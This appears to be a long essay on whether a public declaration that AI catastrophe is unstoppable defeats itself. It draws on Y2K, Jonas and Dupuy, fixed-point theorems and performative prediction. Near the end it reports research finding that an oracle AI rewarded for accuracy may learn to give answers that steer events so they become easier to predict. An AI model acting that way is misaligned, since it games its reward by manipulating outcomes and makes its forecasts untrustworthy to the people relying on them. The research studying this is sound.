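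Many useful warnings avoid the problem because they only describe what would happen if people didn't respond. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy gives the example of Bison Futé, a French service that forecasts holiday traffic. It tells drivers how bad the roads would be if nobody changed plans. If enough of them leave a day early and the jam never forms, the forecast wasn't wrong, because it was conditional. Dupuy reserves the word "prophet" for someone who claims to announce the only future there will be.

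### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem is the subject of the best-known modern dispute about a warning that people heeded. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In 2000, a bank's program that calculated the age of an account opened in 1998 by subtracting 98 from 00 would get minus 98 years instead of two. Nobody knew how many programs contained such errors, or how far a failure in one would spread to others.

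Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the Y2K computer problem to wide attention in his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000", then urged companies for years to repair their systems. Predictions varied widely. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%, and some survivalists stocked up on food because they expected power grids and banks to collapse. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US federal government alone spent about $8.5 billion.

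Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The power stayed on and the banks opened, though some systems failed. An American system for processing spy-satellite data went down for several days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error for months.

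Many engineers regard the Y2K repairs as a success. They had found serious faults in testing and corrected them, and a US Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted. Countries and small businesses that had prepared little also had few serious problems, which suggests that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from other people's work, because suppliers sold the same corrected software everywhere.

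The benefit of the repairs is the damage they prevented, but people could observe only the damage that still occurred. Comparing prepared countries with unprepared ones can't show what would have happened without the repairs, because repairs in one country affected others. The faults that engineers found in testing are better evidence, since someone can work out what each would have done. They support a middle position, that repairing critical systems was worthwhile and checking everything else was often not, but they can't show how failures would have combined.

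The uneventful New Year of 2000 is almost no evidence about whether the Y2K warnings were right, because nothing would have happened whether the repairs had averted a real danger or the danger had been imaginary. An observer who knows about the repairs should therefore not lose much trust in the people who issued the warnings, but someone who has forgotten the repairs will remember only that experts predicted a disaster that didn't happen. Dupuy's 2005 paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* gives a psychological reason for this. People regard a catastrophe as impossible until it happens, so when prevention succeeds, the catastrophe still seems impossible and the prevention seems to have been unnecessary.

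Landau-Taylor's essay shows how warnings can lose credibility this way. He argues that people give a predicted apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, and he expects readers to weigh new predictions, including those about AI, against the record of failed ones. His list of failed apocalypses includes the 1970s fear that industrial pollution would poison the world. Yet he also says that most wealthy countries mandated cleaner technology in that decade. If fear of pollution helped bring in those laws, the forecast failed partly because people acted on it. Other items on his list, such as the famines that Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s, look more like ordinary errors. A fair count of past false alarms would have to separate such errors from warnings that helped prevent the harm they predicted, which nobody can do for many cases.

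The people who warned about the Y2K bug had an advantage over anyone who declares AI catastrophe unstoppable, because they told organisations what to repair and by when.

### Jonas on listening to the prophecy of doom first

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas considered what to do when informed people disagree about whether a powerful technology will bring great benefits or ruin. He argued that if the ruin could include the end of humanity, the bad forecast should count for more in the decision than the good one, even at the risk of false alarms.

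He gave several reasons. Earlier generations could correct most of their mistakes because their tools had small, local effects, but modern technology can affect the whole planet and gather momentum until nobody can reverse it. People may gamble with their own property, but they have no right to risk the existence of humanity, including future people who can't consent. Humanity can do without the greatest possible benefit but cannot survive the greatest possible evil. Jonas also thought people could learn from fear, since they often discover what they value by imagining its loss. He therefore believed they had a duty to imagine distant harms vividly.

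Hans Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," in a passage that appears in Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. He argued that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well, since being wrong might be their achievement. Dupuy adds that a prophet whose catastrophe does arrive fares no better, because people may accuse him of having caused it.

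Fear can produce laws. In an interview published by the Brazilian institute IHU Unisinos (2020), Catherine and Raphaël Larrère, who write on environmental ethics, mention foresters whose alarming rhetoric helped win laws on replanting mountains. They distinguish such alarm from Jonas's more methodical approach, which includes the catastrophe in plans for the future so that people can avoid it.

Jonas's rule is for making decisions, not predictions. A government that follows it would guard against an AI catastrophe even if it thought one improbable, so it would not need to call the catastrophe probable, let alone certain. The rule is unclear when both choices come with a prophecy of doom. Opponents of a halt in AI development, for example, might say that a halt would let a hostile state build the decisive system first. Jonas would then have to compare the evidence for the two prophecies, which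 his rule was supposed to make less necessary.

### Dupuy's paradox

Dupuy accepts Jonas's aim but thinks such warnings fail because people may know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, a problem that more evidence can't solve. He illustrates both the problem and a remedy with the philosopher Günther Anders's retelling of the story of Noah. Tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously, Noah dresses as a mourner. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He replies that they have died, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

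The paradox of what Dupuy calls "enlightened doomsaying" comes from four premises:

1. People will not act to prevent a catastrophe until they believe in it.
2. They do not really believe in a catastrophe that they regard as one possibility among several, so the doomsayer must present it as a fixed part of the future.
3. The doomsayer's purpose is to make them prevent it.
4. If they prevent it, it never happens, so it was never a fixed part of the future.

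To succeed, a doomsayer must convince people that a catastrophe is inevitable so that they act to prevent it, which shows that it wasn't inevitable. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of Dupuy's book on the subject, reports that he wants people to treat catastrophes as unavoidable and to predict them "so that they will not come true".

The paradox does not arise in everyday thinking about time, which Dupuy calls "occurring time". In this view, the future branches like a decision tree. The doomsayer describes one branch and people choose another, which is how Bison Futé works. But Dupuy thinks people discount a disaster on a branch they may never take, so this solution gives up the credibility the second premise requires.

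Dupuy's alternative is "projected time", in which past and future form a loop. People treat the future as fixed and react to it, and their reactions bring it about. A prophet who wants to be right must look for a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. His favourite example is French economic planning after the Second World War. Planners consulted widely to produce a picture of the future that was attractive enough to want and credible enough to act on, and people helped make it real by acting on it.

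A catastrophe cannot be a fixed point of this kind, because people who saw it coming would prevent it. Complete safety can't be one either, because people who were sure that nothing would go wrong would stop taking the precautions that kept them safe. Dupuy therefore proposes a future in which people avert the catastrophe "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small weight, ε, and says that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε only because ε is greater than zero. If ε were zero, there would be no threat to make people cautious.

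Dupuy finds an example in the Cold War, when the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that everyone had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected the world by keeping leaders from becoming complacent. Both explanations fit the history, which makes his theory hard to test.

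Anyone who cites Dupuy in defence of declaring catastrophe certain has misunderstood him. His 2020 article attacks the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the end of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, called collapse certain by 2030, give or take a few years, and said that people could now change its course only marginally, which comes close to declaring it unstoppable. Dupuy replies that such announcements discourage people from acting and so make collapse more likely, just as blithe optimism does. Some of these writers attribute to him the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they believe it is certain, which he rejects as absurd. He instead recommends prophesying that the catastrophe will be avoided, while keeping it faintly visible in the prophecy, like a watermark.

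Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear weapons policy, argues that enlightened doomsaying is difficult to put into practice, and warns that people who see no way to apply it may just hope for luck. It also requires everyone to organise their actions around the same future, though some people profit from the activity that causes the danger. An AI company that expects to win the race, or an investor with a well-stocked bunker, may see little reason to take part. Other critics object that treating the future as fixed leaves citizens nothing to debate.

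It is also unclear whether ε is a probability. In 2005 Dupuy treated it as a strange kind of probability that behaved like those in quantum mechanics, but by 2020 he said that nobody could assign probabilities to this kind of uncertainty. The useful part of his answer also may not need projected time. If a small risk will grow when people relax, they have an ordinary reason to stay careful, and that reason can be described with a branching future.

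### Who could act on "nothing can be done"

Venn defined fatalism as the doctrine that events that in fact depend partly on human action will happen whether people try to help or hinder them. He thought it hard to state without contradiction. A declaration that AI catastrophe is unstoppable comes close to fatalism whenever people could have made a difference. Someone who fully believes it has no reason to try to prevent the catastrophe. Theys (2020), in *Prospective, catastrophe et collapsologie*, makes this his main criticism of the collapsologists. He credits them with alerting the public to serious risks, but says that by announcing collapse as certain they undermine every reason to try to avoid it.

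Such a declaration can still defeat itself if people only half believe it. Imagine that a hearer divides their belief between three possibilities: that catastrophe won't happen anyway, that effort could prevent it, and that nothing can. Effort helps only in the second case, where it might reduce the probability of catastrophe by, say, 20 percentage points. All the figures here are invented:

| Hearer | Won't happen anyway | Preventable | Hopeless | Expected benefit of effort |
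|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent, before the declaration | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3 points |
| Complacent, half persuaded | 30% | 40% | 30% | 8 points |
| Already worried, before the declaration | 10% | 80% | 10% | 16 points |
| Already worried, half persuaded | 5% | 45% | 50% | 9 points |
| Anyone, fully persuaded | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

The declaration gives complacent hearers more reason to act, because they lose their confidence that all will be well before they lose hope, but it gives worried hearers less reason to act. A speaker might therefore rouse the general public while discouraging the researchers and campaigners who were already at work. The carpenter in Anders's story and the king of Nineveh resemble the half-persuaded hearer. The carpenter feared the flood but still thought an ark was worth building.

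Other people may hear an accusation or a challenge. In his 1932 speech, Baldwin first sounded like a fatalist, saying that it was impossible to abolish flying and that mankind had never gone back on an invention. Then he told the young that if their consciences ever turned against the air weapon, "the thing will be done", and that if civilisation perished, they must not blame the old. Blaming people makes sense only if they could have acted differently, so a young listener who felt accused had already rejected the fatalism. The reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 post who took up alignment research because the experts could not be relied on seems to have heard it similarly.

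People who fully believe that catastrophe is unstoppable may also act for reasons other than prevention. *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* cites the French philosopher Simone Weil, who was certain that a collapse was coming but continued to oppose oppression and prepare for a "new civilisation" until her death in 1943. Her example shows that certainty of catastrophe need not lead to moral resignation. But she was preparing for what would come after the collapse, and human extinction would leave nothing to prepare for. A believer could still try to delay extinction, but that would make the declaration false only if the delay lasted long enough for someone to find a way to prevent it.

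Venn also described how people talk themselves into helplessness. They admit that a few individuals could act differently but say the effect would be too small, and they admit that many people acting differently would have a large effect but say it won't happen. Someone reasoning this way about AI would say that one engineer's resignation changes nothing and that a mass refusal by engineers is unrealistic. Both forecasts may be true, but they don't show that the engineers are unable to refuse, because confidently predicting what people will do doesn't compel them to do it.

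### Whether doomsayers may exaggerate

If half-belief can mobilise people, a speaker who privately thinks the situation is merely bad might be tempted to call it hopeless. The best argument for doing so is that if officials routinely discount what worried scientists tell them, an accurate statement will leave them too optimistic, while an exaggerated one may leave them with roughly the right belief. When everyone's life is at stake, a lie that prevents catastrophe seems a small wrong. Anders's Noah chose his costume to exploit his neighbours' superstition and spite. Jonas wondered whether politics might eventually have to resort to something like Plato's "noble lie".

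Dupuy acknowledges that traditional prophecy involves deception. The prophet pretends to see a future that doesn't depend on his listeners, but he has secretly allowed for their reactions, and the method works better if they don't know this. Dupuy also describes a more democratic version, in which a group or its representatives openly adopt a picture of the future and treat it as fixed. Everyone knows that the picture depends on what they do, so this version doesn't require deception. French planning worked this way.

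The case against exaggeration is particularly strong when a speaker exaggerates hopelessness. Overstating a danger at least pushes trusting listeners to do something about it, whereas a speaker who overstates hopelessness relies on listeners to disbelieve part of the message. The people who trust the speaker most are the least likely to disbelieve it, so they are the ones who will give up. The lie may also lead them to make private decisions, such as whether to have children or save money, that they would never have made if they had known what the speaker really thought.

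If people were caught inventing despair about AI, later warnings would lose credibility too. Landau-Taylor says that the models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes famine, came largely from activist scientists who openly aimed to terrify world leaders. He also gives physical reasons for doubting the models, and scientists with a political aim may still be right. But he can use their aim to argue against their science, and critics would have a much stronger argument against anyone caught inventing despair about AI.

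The opposite temptation is to hide sincere despair. The best argument for hiding it is that despairing people are often wrong, and spreading their despair could then help cause the catastrophe they expect. A respected researcher who privately thinks the work is futile might be tired, or might have overlooked something a younger colleague will find. Nobody has a duty to announce every dark thought, and keeping quiet about one is different from professing a hope one doesn't have.

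But silence can do harm too. Dupuy complained in 2005 that energy and climate experts, afraid of causing panic, had informed only governments, which did nothing. Despair about one course of action can also be a reason to try another. MIRI argued for an international halt partly because it was pessimistic about solving alignment in time. If its researchers had hidden that pessimism to protect morale, donors might have kept funding technical work that the researchers thought would fail, and the public would have missed a serious argument for stopping.

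A speaker who despairs can be honest without demanding full belief by giving reasons for the conclusion and saying how often similar judgements have been wrong. Listeners can then look for flaws in the reasoning. Someone who has considered every course of action and sincerely thinks all of them will fail is in a harder position, because they can't truthfully offer Venn's hypothetical statement that people will survive if they change. A private citizen in that position may reasonably stay silent, but a scientific adviser has much less excuse when a minister asks directly, since the answer may decide whether the government funds safety research, treaty negotiations, or neither.

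## Can a public forecast of catastrophe be correct?

Publishing a forecast may also change the probability it describes, which makes it harder for a scientific adviser to give the minister an accurate figure. Venn doubted that a forecaster could correct for this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, attribute a broader version of that doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy it described.

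Two papers from 1954 concluded that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reactions to a forecast and still be right. "The Predictability of Social Events", by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, considered the market price of a commodity, which depends partly on what suppliers expect it to be. "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions", by Herbert Simon, considered polls that change how people vote.

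### The fixed-point theorem

A public forecast, unlike a private one, is announced to the people it concerns, and their response can affect the outcome. Let *P* be the announced probability of an AI catastrophe, and let *p* be the actual probability after people have responded to the announcement. The reaction function *R* gives the actual probability for each announced one, so *p* = *R*(*P*). The forecast is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*, meaning that *P* is a fixed point of *R*.

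Suppose that alarm leads people to take precautions, so that when they believe the probability of catastrophe is *P*, the actual probability is *R*(*P*) = 0.6 − 0.4*P*. (This function and the others below are hypothetical.) If people initially think the risk is 10%, they do little, and the actual probability is 56%. An expert who privately predicts 56% is right, but if the expert announces 56%, people take more precautions and the probability falls to about 38%. Announcing 38% instead would reassure them, and the probability would rise to about 45%. The correct announcement is the solution to *P* = 0.6 − 0.4*P*, which is 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. People who hear 43% take just enough precautions to make the risk 43%.

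The theorem, in its simplest form, guarantees at least one such forecast whenever *R* is continuous, which means that the actual probability never jumps in response to a tiny change in the announcement. The proof for a single probability is short:

1. Let *g*(*P*) = *R*(*P*) − *P*, the amount by which the actual probability exceeds the announced one.
2. At *P* = 0, *g*(0) = *R*(0), which is at least 0 because no probability is negative.
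3. At *P* = 1, *g*(1) = *R*(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no probability exceeds 1.
4. Since *R* is continuous, *g* is too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that goes from at least 0 to at most 0 equals 0 somewhere on the way.
5. Wherever *g*(*P*) = 0, *R*(*P*) = *P*, so that forecast is correct.

On a square graph with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the actual probability on the vertical axis, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the two probabilities are equal. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

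The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the correct forecast. In the example above, an expert who kept announcing corrected figures would approach 43%. The philosopher Roger Buck thought this kind of convergence was what made correct public prediction possible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood the theorem. If *R*(*P*) = 1 − *P*, for instance, announcing 90% makes the actual probability 10%, and correcting the forecast to 10% makes it 90%, so the corrections never converge. A forecast of 50% would still be correct, and someone who knows *R* can calculate it without announcing any wrong figures first.

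When forecasters proceed by trial and error, the result depends on the slope of *R*. Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that repeated correction leads to a nearby fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1. With a steeper slope, each correction makes the error larger.

### Five ways people might react

The table gives five possible reaction functions for AI catastrophe. The last column shows the actual probability after someone declares catastrophe certain and everyone believes it.

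| Curve | *R*(*P*) | Correct public forecasts | *R*(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Alarm mobilises people | 0.6 − 0.4*P* | about 0.43 | 0.2 |
| B. Pessimism feeds itself | 0.1 up to *P* = 0.2, then a straight line up to 0.9 at *P* = 0.8, then 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C. Alarm mobilises people until they give up | 0.5 − 0.4*P* up to *P* = 0.75, then a straight line up to 1 at *P* = 1 | about 0.36, and 1 | 1 |
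| D. Alarm triggers a single decisive response | 0.8 below *P* = 0.5, and 0.2 from there on | none | 0.2 |
| E. No forecast makes any difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under curve A, the example already described, anyone who declares catastrophe certain will be badly wrong, because the announcement cuts the probability to 20%. This fits Dupuy's view that a catastrophe cannot be a fixed point. But a 43% risk of catastrophe can be a fixed point, and that is still a high risk.

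Under curve B, hopeful people work hard and succeed, while pessimistic people stop trying. Announcements of 10%, 50% and 90% are all correct, but 50% is unstable. If the forecaster announces 55% by mistake, the actual probability is about 57%. Announcing 57% raises it to about 59%, and further corrections take it to 90%. Starting from 45%, the same process ends at 10%. Merton's bank has this structure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar curve, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, for a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run.

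Curve C combines mobilisation with despair. As the forecast rises to 75%, people work harder and the actual probability falls to 20%. Beyond 75% they begin to give up, and if they are sure of catastrophe they stop trying and it happens. Certain catastrophe is now a fixed point, which contradicts Dupuy's view, but it is unstable. If the forecaster announces 95%, enough people keep working to bring the probability down to 84%. Announcing 84% lowers it to 49%, and announcing 49% lowers it to 30%. Further corrections settle at about 36%, so despair is self-fulfilling under C only if it is complete.

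Curve D might describe a government that will halt AI development if the official forecast reaches 50%, but not otherwise. Any forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 80%, and any forecast of 50% or more cuts it to 20%. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 30 percentage points. The theorem does not apply because *R* is discontinuous at 50%, where it jumps from above the diagonal to below it.

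Under curve E, catastrophe is certain whatever anyone announces.

### "Unstoppable" and self-fulfilling despair

Someone who declares AI catastrophe unstoppable has to accept curve E, because if the catastrophe will happen whatever people do, it will also happen whatever they hear. However, *R* would also be 1 everywhere if people could prevent the catastrophe but no forecast would ever persuade them to, perhaps because they ignore forecasters. Proof that E was the right curve would therefore show that forecasts were useless, but would leave open whether people could prevent the catastrophe.

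A critic who calls the declaration self-fulfilling is describing the right-hand end of curve C, where people believe that catastrophe is certain, give up, and so make it certain. If they had heard 36% instead, the probability would have been 36%, so the declaration passes Biggs's counterfactual test. Under curve E, no other belief would have helped, so the declaration is correct without being self-fulfilling. Using "self-fulfilling" for any fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues do, would blur this distinction.

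Curves C and E have the same value at *P* = 1, so if everyone believes the declaration and catastrophe follows, the outcome fits both. Telling them apart would require knowing what would have happened after a milder forecast, which nobody made. Earlier reactions might provide some evidence. For example, if a forecast of 60% had once led governments to pass laws that plainly made AI safer, curve E would be hard to believe. But this evidence would be indirect, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

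The difference matters while there is still time to act, because people on curve C, unlike those on curve E, can escape by changing their minds.

### Choosing between correct forecasts

Under curve B, an announced forecast of either 10% or 90% will be correct if the public believes it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Anyone who wants to avoid the catastrophe has a reason to prefer 10%, and announcing it involves no deception.

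This justifies optimism as a policy only if the forecaster has identified the curve correctly. If people follow curve A, announcing 10% makes them complacent and the probability is 56%. Under curve C, the same announcement results in a probability of 46%. A forecaster who is unsure of the curve therefore takes a serious risk by choosing an optimistic number on the grounds that it might fulfil itself. Whether people respond to alarm with effort or resignation is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

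The correct forecast may not be the most useful one either. Under C, announcing a 75% risk lowers the actual risk the most, to 20%, but makes the forecast 55 points too high. The only correct forecast short of certainty is about 36%, so an honest forecaster accepts about 16 points more risk than one who is willing to exaggerate. This is the strongest numerical case for exaggeration, but it depends on the public continuing to believe a forecaster whose figures are far too high. Announcing 75% is also dangerous if the forecaster has misjudged the level at which people begin to give up.

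### What a forecaster would have to know

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a correct public forecast may exist but be impossible to find. To calculate it, the forecaster must know *R*, including how much people will believe the announcement.

Which forecasts are correct can depend on how much people trust the forecaster. Suppose that people follow curve C but only half trust the forecaster. They start out thinking that the risk is 10% and move halfway towards whatever figure they hear. A declaration of certain catastrophe then raises their belief to 55%, and they work hard enough to bring the actual probability down to 28%. With full trust, the same declaration would have made catastrophe certain. Under half-trust, a forecast of *P* leads to an actual probability of 0.48 − 0.2*P*, which equals *P* only when *P* is 40%, so a forecast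 of 100% is no longer self-fulfilling.

A small mistake about belief may have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes K. W. Rothschild's 1964 extension of the theory to farm prices that swing from season to season as farmers adjust to earlier prices. With a perfect public forecast, the swings shrink and the price settles, but with an imperfect one the price never reaches equilibrium.

In more complicated cases, a correct public forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This result concerns markets and may not carry over to AI. But a serious forecast of AI catastrophe would use many kinds of data, from laboratory experiments to diplomacy, so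 the simple theorem gives little reassurance that a correct one exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one correct prediction conceptually exists.

Other critics doubted that the mathematics applied to people at all. In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling*, the mathematician Aubert (1984) complained that social scientists were borrowing the prestige of physics, and that in many universities there was "no better way to impress or silence a colleague" than to cite a deep theorem. He also objected that Simon's proof treats something as continuous that isn't, that it uses mathematics alone to establish what is possible, and that it is redundant, because everyone knows from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

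The astronomer John Barrow raised the objection about continuity in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Vote totals do change by whole votes, but this hardly matters in a large electorate. If the result can jump by only one vote at a time, some forecast will be right to within one vote. The objection is more serious for AI, because a few presidents or chief executives might make the decisive choices. In curve D, an extreme case, a single government's decision changes the risk by 60 points.

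Uncertainty about such a decision can make *R* continuous again. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the government will act at some threshold between 40% and 60%, with all values equally likely. Averaged over those thresholds, the probability of catastrophe falls smoothly from 80% to 20% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. The fixed point is 50%, which is the correct forecast given what the forecaster knows. But an official who knows the actual threshold could say in advance whether announcing 50% would result in a risk of 80% or 20%.

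Aubert's objection to proving facts by mathematics is also partly right. The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists if people's reactions follow a continuous function, but whether they do is a factual matter. The same figure might frighten people more when a Nobel laureate announces it than when a blogger does, or more in one month than in the next. In that case no single curve describes their reaction. Past elections provide evidence of how people react to election forecasts, but nobody has a comparable record for public forecasts of human extinction.

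### Hermits and trackers

Palacio-Vera's own model is meant to explain why people react differently. In the model, each person decides whether to cooperate in preventing some harm. "Hermits" cooperate when they expect too few others to do so and the common good is in danger. "Trackers" cooperate when they expect enough others to join them. Some people cooperate or refuse regardless of what they expect others to do.

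A forecast that almost nobody will resist the AI race would prompt hermits to resist, because they would see that the work needs doing, and discourage trackers, who would see no point in resisting alone. The forecast therefore tends to defeat itself if hermits predominate and to fulfil itself if trackers do. Palacio-Vera illustrates the difference with drivers, who avoid the road they expect others to take, and bank depositors, who withdraw their money if they expect others to.

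People in the model also learn from their mistakes. If *Z* is the share of people they expected to cooperate and *Y* is the share who did, their next expectation is *Z* + *α*(*Y* − *Z*). They adopt the latest result completely if *α* = 1 and adjust only part of the way if *α* is smaller. If everyone is a hermit and *α* = 1, cooperation swings up and down forever, because everyone starts helping when too few people cooperate and stops when too many do. With *α* below 1, or with some trackers in the group, the swings shrink and cooperation settles at a level that depends on people's incentives.

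A public forecast can therefore sometimes be right even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. When a group includes a significant proportion of hermits, later adjustments cancel the forecast's initial effect, so the forecaster can correctly predict the level at which cooperation will settle. A group made up only of trackers has no such level, because almost any amount of cooperation can sustain itself. In that group, a public forecast comes true only if everyone fully believes it, and a forecaster who knows that they won't may privately predict something different. In Palacio-Vera's example, the forecaster announces that seven-eighths of people will cooperate but knows that only half that share will, and so correctly predicts seven-sixteenths in private.

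The hopeful conclusion depends on several rounds of error and adjustment. Forecasts of how many people will work on AI safety next year could go through such rounds, but there might be no second round for a forecast of catastrophe. Palacio-Vera also acknowledges that the results depend on assumptions, including the absence of thresholds. Many important steps in AI policy do have thresholds; for example, a treaty may achieve nothing until the last major power signs it.

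### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road and sends so many drivers there that it fills up. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020. Machine learning had usually assumed that data come from a fixed source, so the best model was the one with the smallest average error on those data. Perdomo and his colleagues instead let the data depend on which model a company uses.

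This gives "best" two possible meanings. A performatively stable model has the smallest error on the data that its own use generates, so retraining on those data would produce the same model, which makes it a fixed point. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error when each candidate is judged on the data that it would generate. For suitably smooth measures of error, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The precise condition is *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* measures the strength of that response, *γ* how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* how sensitive the error's slope is to changes in the data.

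Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a company sees never show that another model would have done better. They also point out that a company can predict well either by learning what people are like or by steering them into behaving more predictably. Sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction is to influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, mentions medical predictions, which doctors want early enough to prevent the illness.

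Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops the requirement of continuity and proves that a forecaster can always be right on average by choosing announcements at random, and that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently from data. Under curve D, the forecaster could announce 49% slightly less than half the time and 50% otherwise. The average announcement and the average actual probability would then both be about 49.5%. Being right on average is useful for a school that makes predictions about thousands of pupils, but it would not help much with a single catastrophe, because either figure would still be wrong by about 30 points.

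Perdomo also shows that being right on average can be of very little use. In his example, the actual probability is one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes announcements of 50% and just over 50% is right on average, but the forecasts don't help distinguish cases in which the event happens from cases in which it doesn't. The forecaster could instead make the outcome 99% predictable by announcing 0% or 100%. Those two forecasts are equally accurate, but people would care enormously which one the forecaster chose if the event were a catastrophe.

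### When accuracy rewards influence

Institutions often use a proper scoring rule to reward forecasters for accuracy. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast *P* by (*P* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If forecasts have no effect on events, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

If forecasts do affect events, this is no longer true. The expected penalty for a correct forecast of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at either 0% or 100%. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by making the event more predictable, in whichever direction is easier. Under curve B, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so forecasters can expect the same score in a fairly safe world as in a nearly doomed one. Under curve C, the forecast of 36%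 has an expected penalty of about 0.23, while a forecaster who declares catastrophe certain, and whom everyone believes, gets a perfect score.

The incentive can also lead to incorrect forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers a forecast that pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. Suppose the true probability would be 80% if the forecaster announced 80%, and any change in the announcement shifts it by a fifth as much. Announcing 80% is then correct and has an expected penalty of 0.160. But the forecaster scores best by announcing 90%, which overstates the danger, raises the true probability to 82% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.154. Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule creates some incentive of this kind unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In his other model, an extreme forecast makes the outcome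 less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. The incentive then favours less extreme forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after its own influence on events. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For events with two possible outcomes, they could design scoring rules that made the error as small as they liked, provided that the forecast's influence was bounded. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

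These incentives probably have little effect on people who predict human extinction. They would not be alive to collect a reward, and most of them would prefer to be wrong. Incentives might matter more for forecasts of intermediate events, such as the failure of a safety bill, because commentators could still build a reputation by predicting them correctly. Oesterheld and his colleagues were mainly concerned with "oracle" AI, a proposed system that only answers questions, which some researchers consider safer than one that acts. If training rewards an oracle for accuracy and its answers influence events, it may learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

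Chan suggests paying human experts a fixed salary and auditing them for false reports, but admits it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm. Treutlein and Hudson examine systems that match their forecasts to their beliefs without trying to exploit the forecasts' effects. These systems can settle only on fixed points, which makes them more honest. Which fixed point they reach depends on details such as the starting point, so under curve B they might still settle on 90%.

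### Forecasts with an "if"

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by giving a separate probability for each course of action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one leads to distancing and few infections, while a low one leads to no distancing and many infections. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. The climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also take this form, giving future temperatures for different levels of emissions.

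The same method works for curve D, which has no correct single forecast. The adviser can tell the minister that the risk is 80% without a halt and 20% with one. Conditional forecasts also make it easier to examine a declaration that catastrophe is unstoppable. The speaker would have to give a figure near 100% for a verified international halt, for a halt by one country, for a large increase in safety research, and for every other option. Critics could then dispute each figure separately.

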